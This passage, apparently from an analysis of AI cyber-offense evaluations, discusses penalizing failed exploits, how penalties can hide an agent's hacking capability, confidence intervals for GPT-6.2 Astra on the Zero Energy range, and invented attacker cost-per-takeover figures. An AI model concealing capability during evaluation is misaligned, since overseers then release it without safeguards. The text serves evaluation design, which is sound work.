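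Penalties would also make models harder to compare. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers already give agents different tools and instructions, which makes their results hard to compare. If each developer also chose its own penalties, a model's rank might depend more on the scoring than on the model.

A more serious safety concern is that penalties can hide a capability. If an agent is told that a failed exploit will end the run, it may find a promising flaw in the network but not try to exploit it. It would then score zero, the same as an agent that found nothing. A developer might release the model without safeguards as a result, and an attacker who didn't mind failing could tell it to try the exploit. Evaluators who want to measure the most a model can do therefore have good reason not to penalize failure.

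This is a strong argument for running tests without penalties, but it doesn't justify publishing only their results. Evaluators can publish the plain counts and calculate penalised scores from the logs under several assumptions. Readers who dislike one penalty can use another, and the original score stays comparable.

However, penalties applied afterwards can't change what the agent did. An agent under no pressure to be careful may make a lot of noise that it could easily have avoided. To measure how well it adapts, evaluators would need a separate set of runs in which the agent is told that being noticed ends the attempt. If its success rate fell from 90% to 85%, it mostly didn't need the noise to succeed. A fall to 20% would be harder to interpret, since the agent might be unable to work quietly or might have become too cautious.

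### What twelve successes on Zero Energy leave open

Zero Energy, which AISI built in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, is a good test of what such data could add, because GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts and its score can't go any higher. At 95% confidence, its true success rate could be as low as 74%. That is precise enough for most purposes, so another hundred runs on the same network would add little.

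For an attack on a single guarded company, the most important missing figure is how often defenders would have stopped the agent. Evaluators could give the logs of the 12 runs to an experienced security team and ask when they would have acted. Suppose the team finds nothing worth acting on in four runs, but in the other eight finds a serious alert early enough to stop the attack. A company that acts on every such alert would lose its network in 4 of 12 attacks (33%), and one that acts on half of them would lose it in 8 (67%).

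The estimates also need correcting for the faulty router, which gave the agents a better starting position. If an attacker could reach an equally good position only half the time, they would fall to 17% and 33%. Rerunning the test with a repaired router would replace this guess with a measurement. Evaluators would also have to find out what happens after the defenders remove the agent, since an attacker who can return the next week has more than one chance.

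All these estimates would still be rough. Even before correcting for the router, the 95% confidence interval for 4 of 12 is about 10% to 65%. A quieter agent might also do better.

An estimate for many weakly defended companies depends more on the cost of computing. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts this at about $50 for the fastest run. The median run took nearly three times as long, so it may have cost about $150. The attacker also has to get into each network. If trying costs $1 per company and works at 2% of them, each successful entry costs $50 on average.

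With these invented figures, an attacker would spend $200 for each network it enters and attacks. If the agent takes over 90% of those networks, each takeover would cost about $222, and at 30% it would cost about $667. Both amounts are small compared with a typical ransom, so the precise success rate matters less here than how many companies the attacker can get into.

For this estimate, one run on each of 12 networks would be much more useful than 12 runs on one network, even though no single result would be precise. Evaluators could model the networks on real small companies, including ones with old software, shared passwords and nobody watching the logs. Building these networks would cost more than repeating Zero Energy, but they wouldn't need its security controls, and many could share basic parts.
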